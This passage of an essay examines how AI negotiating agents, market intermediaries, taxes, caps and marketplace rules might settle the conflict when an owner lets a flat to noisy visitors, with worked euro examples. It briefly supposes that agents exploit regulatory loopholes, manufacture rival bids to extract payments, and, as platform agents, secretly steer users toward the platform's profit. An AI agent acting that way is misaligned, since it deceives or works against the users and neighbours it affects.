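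The same applies to the flat. The visitors would cost the neighbours €400 a month, and turning them away would cost the owner €300. If each of the twenty households pays her €17.50, she collects €350 on top of the family's €1,500, which is €50 more than the visitors offered. Each household is €2.50 better off than if the visitors had come.

The deal is worth €100 a month in total, or €5 per household. If finding everyone, agreeing on shares and collecting the money costs more than that, the deal isn't worth making. At €15 an hour, €5 pays for twenty minutes of one person's time, which is less than most residents' meetings take.

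On a yearly lease, one agreement could last twelve months, so the neighbours might manage without software. Agents would matter more for short stays, because the same gain on a two-night booking comes to about 33 cents per household, too little for any person to negotiate over.

Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to bargain more than people do, because agents can hold many negotiations at once and negotiate for longer. But they describe a home seller's preferences as fairly simple, a matter of price and speed. If that is true of most owners, the neighbours' interests will affect the deal only when the neighbours' agents raise them.

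A reader of Krier's essay objected that easier bargaining has a drawback, because some effort shows what people really want. A neighbour who spends an evening writing to the owner shows that she minds the noise. If software can send the same letter for everybody, the owner can't tell from twenty letters how much any of the senders mind.

The technology is also at an early stage. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) introduced a test of language models that write their own contracts, and described this use as largely unexplored. In *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, from the British government research agency ARIA, a team reports that two agents can negotiate a contract and that it hopes to reach 10, 100 or 1,000 agents, while the street needs at least 21. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) gives an example of how such talks can fail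 needlessly, in which one agent offers a discount only after three refusals and the other walks away after two.

Krier himself says in Justified Posteriors' *Seb Krier on AGI, the Coasean Singularity, and EDM* that negotiating at scale for very little is "a big assumption". He expects deals over noise to come later than uses such as scheduling meetings, partly because local councils would have to adopt the technology.

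### Free riders and holdouts

Even free bargaining might not get the family the flat, because each household would prefer to let the others pay. If two households refuse to pay their €17.50, the other eighteen still raise €315, which is enough, and the two get a quiet street for nothing. If a third also refuses, the total falls to €297.50, which is too little, and the visitors move in.

The agents could make each payment conditional on all the others. That stops a household from declining to pay and still getting the quiet, but it also gives every household a veto. One household might refuse to sign unless it pays nothing. Covering its share would cost the other nineteen 92 cents each, so they would still gain and would probably give in. Then the next household could try the same thing.

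*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) reaches a bleaker conclusion about firms that harm each other by automating too much. Each firm does better by automating, no matter what the others do, so an agreement among all of them to hold back would fail even if negotiating cost nothing. The neighbours' position is less hopeless, because a household whose payment decides the outcome does want to pay. But the paper's point that easy communication doesn't remove the temptation to cheat applies to them too.

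Krier proposes dealing with holdouts through a "bargaining club" for residents who can refuse a project. Each household privately enters the least it would accept, and software uses these figures to make one take-it-or-leave-it offer that pays every household the same amount. He argues that no household gains by exaggerating, because a higher figure doesn't raise its own payment and might lose the deal.

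That is true only while somebody else's figure sets the price. Suppose the neighbours can refuse visitors, each household would accept €12, and the owner can afford €15 each. If every household has to agree, the highest figure sets the price. A household that enters €14 raises everyone's payment to €14, and the owner still accepts because €14 each, or €280 in total, is within what they can afford.

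Krier would also charge people a regular fee based on the sums they claim. At 2% a month, a household that demanded €1,000 to put up with visitors would pay €20, as much as quiet is worth to a typical household here. The fee discourages absurd claims, but honest people with a lot to lose pay it too. A night-shift nurse who would really need €200 pays ten times as much as a neighbour who would need €20.

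### Who has the right to start with

So far, the owner has been free to let to anyone, and the neighbours have had to pay her. If they had a right to quiet, her extra €300 wouldn't cover their €400 loss, so the family would get the flat either way, as Coase's argument predicts. But the right is worth at least €300 a month to whoever has it.

Who holds the right can also change who gets the flat. Krier notes that people often demand far more to give up a right than they would pay to acquire it. Suppose each of 20 households would pay €12 for quiet but would want €20 to give it up. If the owner has the right, the neighbours can raise only €240 and the visitors come. If the neighbours have it, the owner can't afford the €400 and the family moves in. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) cites related work on software agents that learn as they act, which may ignore the harm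 they do to each other when there are no property rights, though suitable payments between them can correct this.

Krier would start from the rights that courts have already established and leave it to democratic politics to change them. Agents would make the conflict over noise easier to settle, but somebody would still have to decide who owes whom.

Paying owners to refuse visitors gives owners a reason to seek offers from visitors. An owner who always meant to let to a family could first get a bid from a party business, then ask the street's residents for €350 to refuse it. An agent instructed to get the best price might well find this tactic.

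Wealth also affects the outcome. On a poorer street, each household might be able to pay only €10 for the same quiet. The neighbours would raise €200, which would be too little to keep the visitors out, and over time party flats would concentrate where people could least afford to stop them. Krier suggests that governments could give poorer people vouchers for agents, much as courts provide public defenders, but a voucher would get the neighbours a better negotiator without giving them more money to offer.

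He would therefore replace payments with equally weighted votes on questions such as a neighbourhood's character. That protects poor residents, but equal votes don't reflect how much each person minds. Twenty households that each lose €1 would outvote an owner who loses €300, and they could also vote against a family they didn't like.

Bargaining does even less about rising rents, because Coase's argument concerns waste and a rent increase is mostly a transfer from tenants to landlords. By the rough Barcelona estimate given earlier, one more tourist flat costs local tenants about €220 a month in total, and their landlords gain the same amount. If agents bargained for everybody, the landlords' agents could therefore offer as much to bring visitors in as the tenants' agents offered to keep them out.

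### Paying sellers for results

In the Meaning Alignment Institute's *Market Intermediaries* (June 2025), Klingefjord and Edelman doubt that personal agents can bargain well for consumers, arguing that Google has no reason to manage a billion different contracts worth $20 each. They propose a market intermediary, an AI agent that contracts for many buyers at once and pays sellers according to how much good they do.

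Klingefjord and Edelman attribute much of what is wrong with markets to contracts that measure the wrong thing. The results people care about are expensive to check, so sellers charge by the hour or by subscription instead. Sellers also know more than buyers about what their products do, and they control the data that might show buyers the effects. Each buyer has too little power to negotiate better terms. A contract with one person also leaves out the friends and neighbours her well-being depends on.

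Some industries already pay for results. Airlines can pay for engine maintenance by the hour of flight, and some insurers pay health providers according to patients' health. Klingefjord and Edelman think paying for results is rare because the result has to be easy to measure, cheap to check and equally visible to both sides. They expect AI to make all of these conditions easier to meet, for example by interviewing thousands of customers.

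Their design has five parts, which they illustrate with car repair:

| Part | What it does for car repair | What it might do for the flat |
|---|---|---|
| Assessor | Finds out what each driver wants from a repair and later checks whether she got it | Asks the family and the neighbours what they want, then checks on them each month |
| Bundler | Groups drivers with similar cars or needs and finds suitable garages | Groups the family with the twenty households |
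| Contract builder | Sets a lowest and a highest price, depending on the result | Offers a basic rent and a bonus for quiet months |
| Central mechanism | Gives work to garages based on their bids and past results | Sends more tenants to owners with good records |
| Working capital | Pays or insures garages while they wait for results | Advances the owner her bonus |

Suppose the family pays €1,500 and each neighbouring household adds €18 for every month the building stays quiet. The owner gets €1,860 in a quiet month and €1,500 in a noisy one. She earns more from the family than from the visitors if more than five months in six are quiet. This is Coase's bargain again, with the intermediary organising it. It has the same weakness, because a household that stays out of the group gets the quiet without paying.

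It also gives the households that do join a reason to lie, since each saves €18 if the month counts as noisy. Klingefjord and Edelman recognise that customers may misreport and that garages may bribe them for good reviews. They propose a neutral assessor as a remedy, but *Teaming Up with AI* (2026), on contracts that pay AI companies for results, points out that the evaluation is often done by AI and is generally imprecise and costly.

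A noise meter in the stairwell would be harder to fool, but it would measure only noise, so an oligarch who was never there would score best. A contract that pays for quiet would therefore reward the owner for the kind of let that Edelman worried about, unless the assessor also noticed that nobody lived there. The intermediary has to specify what matters, as an owner does when instructing an agent, and it has the same problem with anything it leaves out.

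Klingefjord and Edelman accept that if checking costs too much compared with the gain, sellers will go back to working on whatever is easy to measure, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts. For this flat, the gain is €5 per household each month, so the assessor's interviews with everyone would have to cost less than that. Some results are also outside the seller's control. For example, the owner could lose her bonus if the house next door fills with stag parties.

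### The pilot

The institute planned to test an intermediary with 200 people in summer 2025, in the market for social events. An AI system would interview participants about what was missing from their social lives, then spend money on activities for them. *LLM Market Intermediaries*, an undated funding proposal, scheduled the test for the autumn, with a budget of $100 per participant. Organisers would receive the money only if participants reported a meaningful and positive experience.

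The proposal compares these participants with a control group who spend their own money as usual. If that means the control group does not get the $100, the comparison would favour the intermediary, because people tend to enjoy an evening more when someone else pays. It would be fairer to give both groups the money and let the control group choose how to spend it.

The Meaning Alignment Institute team promised a paper on its funding page, *AI-driven market alternatives for a post-AGI world*, and later added that the project was funded and well under way. The team also warned that a pilot with 200 participants would not include the bad actors, "system-gamers" and arbitrageurs who might wreck the scheme at a larger scale. So even a successful pilot would not have shown whether the scheme could handle false reports.

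In August 2025, the Meaning Alignment Institute's *Looking for testers for a Social App* asked for volunteers to try an app that suggests small activities for friends to do together. The institute planned to add contracts only once the app worked well. In December, Edelman and colleagues still listed the main difficulties as open research questions, including how to measure flourishing cheaply and how to account for people's dependence on their community. In April 2026, the posts listed on the institute's site included no results from the pilot, and the institute does not appear to have published any since.

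### Who controls the intermediary

An intermediary that bargains for thousands of people needs enough power to make large sellers negotiate. *Teaming Up with AI* supports this point by predicting that if a few companies come to dominate AI, only customers with market power of their own will be able to negotiate payment by results.

The same power could harm the people it is supposed to serve. *Market Design for AI* (2026) proposes an intermediary that would negotiate with AI firms on behalf of writers and other creators. It studies a regulated intermediary because a private one might not serve its members faithfully. Klingefjord and Edelman prefer audited nonprofits that compete for members and publish their methods. Competition is a safeguard, but it works against the purpose of pooling, since twenty small intermediaries would bargain less well than one large one.

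They also object that regulation concentrates power in the state. An intermediary concentrates power too, because it decides what counts as a good result for everybody in the group. A resident who dislikes the city's noise rules can at least vote against the people who made them.

### Taxes, caps and zoning

A tax can lead a price-maximising agent to the right tenant without giving it any values. If the city charges €400 a month for letting to visitors, the owner keeps only €1,400 of the €1,800 they pay, so her agent picks the family. This is a Pigouvian tax, a charge equal to the harm that an activity does to others. Shahidi and colleagues see the same logic in "pay-per-crawl", a feature from the internet company Cloudflare that lets websites charge AI agents for visiting.

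A tax can help even if the city doesn't know exactly how noisy each group will be. Suppose half of all visitor groups would cost the neighbours €400 and the other half €240, and the city charges every group €320. The owner would keep €1,480 from either kind of group, so she would let to the family instead. That choice loses €60 overall when the visitors would have been the quieter kind. Without the tax, she would let to the noisy groups too, which loses €100 overall. The flat tax is therefore better than none in this case, and a tax that rose with past complaints would be better still.

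A flat tax works badly when each extra let to visitors does more damage than the last. On the street described earlier, each of ten owners earns €300 a month more from visitors, while the first let costs the neighbours €100 a month, the second €200 and so on. All ten owners still switch to visitors if the monthly tax is €250, and none does if it is €350. A cap of two lets works much better, because the best number is two or three. The city could auction the two permits and use the money to compensate the neighbours. The owners' agents would bid up to €300 a month for each permit.

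Zoning is blunter, because it decides in advance what each area is for. A ban on tourist flats, for example, also covers buildings where nobody would mind them. Krier objects that planners can't know why people want to live where they do, and that organised interests learn to capture the rules. He used to live in a part of London that barred cars at certain times, which annoyed taxi drivers and local merchants. He would rather let taxis pay to drive through and let emergencies through free.

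The worry about capture has some basis, since New York's hotels seem to have gained far more from its letting law than tenants did. But a general rule has a large advantage over a careful owner because it also applies to neighbouring houses. If the city requires tenants to live in their homes for most of the year, an oligarch who would have left a home empty has to live in it or look in another city.

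A city could also compensate tenants for higher rents, which bargaining does not address. If one more tourist flat costs local tenants about €220 a month, the city could charge the flat's owner that amount and give the money to the tenants. The figure is an average for Barcelona, and the payments would be hard to target, but tenants would at least receive a share of what landlords gain.

Klingefjord and Edelman object that regulation restrains markets without correcting their incentives. The objection fits a ban that owners still want to evade, but it fits a tax less well, because a tax makes the harmful let less profitable. Price-maximising agents will search for gaps in either, and would need only seconds to find the one some New York owners used, which was to switch to 30-day stays.

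### Rules built into the marketplace

Limits might be easier to enforce in the markets where agents trade. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that a large economy of AI agents is likely to emerge by accident, closely connected to the human one. They would rather design it deliberately, with controls on how far its problems can spread to the human economy. They call any such agent economy a "sandbox", whether or not anyone designed it. Its "permeability" is how easily effects cross between it and the human economy.

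Several of their suggestions could apply to letting. Agents would carry credentials that others can check, such as proof of an owner's licence or a host's record of complaints. Automated systems would monitor for rule-breaking, a second system could freeze a suspicious deal, and human experts would review only the hardest cases. A letting platform built this way could refuse a third tourist flat on a street with a cap of two before any visitors arrived, which would be cheaper than sending inspectors afterwards.

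Tomašev and colleagues also suggest giving every user the same amount of a special currency, so that agents bid for shared resources with equal budgets. They borrow the idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who judged a division fair if nobody would prefer someone else's share to their own. A city might give each household 100 credits a year to spend on objecting to particular lets. The night-shift nurse could spend all of hers objecting to the flat above her bedroom. The credits would show how strongly people object, which an ordinary vote doesn't, without favouring those with more money.

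Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that even with equal credits, better agents may bid more skilfully, and that people with no agent would need some other protection. They also warn that the richest people's agents could be unusually good at exploiting loopholes in regulation. Noise from a let also crosses any boundary drawn around the market, and the platform's rules protect nobody if the owner can arrange the let by telephone instead.

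Who writes the rules also matters, because a platform that earns a commission on each booking has little reason to turn bookings away. When something goes wrong, it may be unclear whether to blame the owner, the platform or the company that made the agent. Tomašev and colleagues suggest treating a group of coordinated agents as one body that can be held responsible, much as the law treats a company.

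### Agents that answer to their users

An owner may not control her agent. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) expect the companies that dominate search, shopping and communication to control most agents by default. These "platform agents" would learn a lot about their users and could steer them towards whatever makes the platform money. Kapoor and colleagues instead want "agent advocates", which would run on a user's own device or in a private cloud and serve only her.

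Shahidi and colleagues draw a similar distinction between agents you bring yourself and "bowling-shoe" agents, which the platform lends you. The platform's agent may work better because it gets more data and access. But an owner's choice of agent could affect who gets the flat. A letting platform's agent might never mention a family that found the flat through a friend, because the platform would earn nothing from them.

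To make user-controlled agents possible, Kapoor and colleagues want public access to computing power and capable models, shared technical standards, and competition rules that stop platforms from shutting out rival agents. They also propose clearinghouses, independent services that secure deals between agents, guard against fraud and monitor harm to outsiders.

They admit that their proposal doesn't solve collective action problems. An agent that answers only to its user will press her interests harder, even when they conflict with the neighbours', so user control alone won't remove the visitors upstairs. It still matters to the other remedies, because a neighbour can't bargain through an agent that secretly works for the letting platform, and an owner can't pass on her values to one.

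### Who has to care, measure and stay honest

The approaches depend on different people doing their part:

| Approach | Who has to care about the neighbours | Who has to measure the harm | Who can cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-aware agents | The owner | Her agent | Applicants who fake their history |
| Bargaining agents | The neighbours themselves | Each household, by naming a sum | Households that won't pay or hold out, and owners who seek out a bad bid |
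| Market intermediaries | Whoever decides what the contract covers | The intermediary | Customers who misreport, sellers who work to the measure, and the intermediary |
| Taxes, caps and marketplace rules | Enough voters or officials | The city, roughly and on average | Owners who use loopholes, and businesses that lobby |

Value-aware agents require the most from owners. Taxes and caps require only that owners obey the law, so they are better suited to the owners who worry people most. But they don't adjust well to small differences that a thoughtful owner would notice, such as a group of visitors who would cause no trouble.

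A city could combine a rule with bargaining. Krier already relies on the state to enforce contracts and set the outer limits of what agents may do. Suppose the law barred owners from letting to visitors unless fifteen of the twenty households agreed, and every household received the same payment. If each would accept €12, the owner could pay €240 and keep €60 of her extra rent. If each needed €20, the payments would exceed her extra rent and she would choose the family. No single household could block the deal, and nobody could have quiet at the others' expense. The night-shift nurse would still lose out, because fifteen neighbours could accept €12 each for noise that costs her €200.
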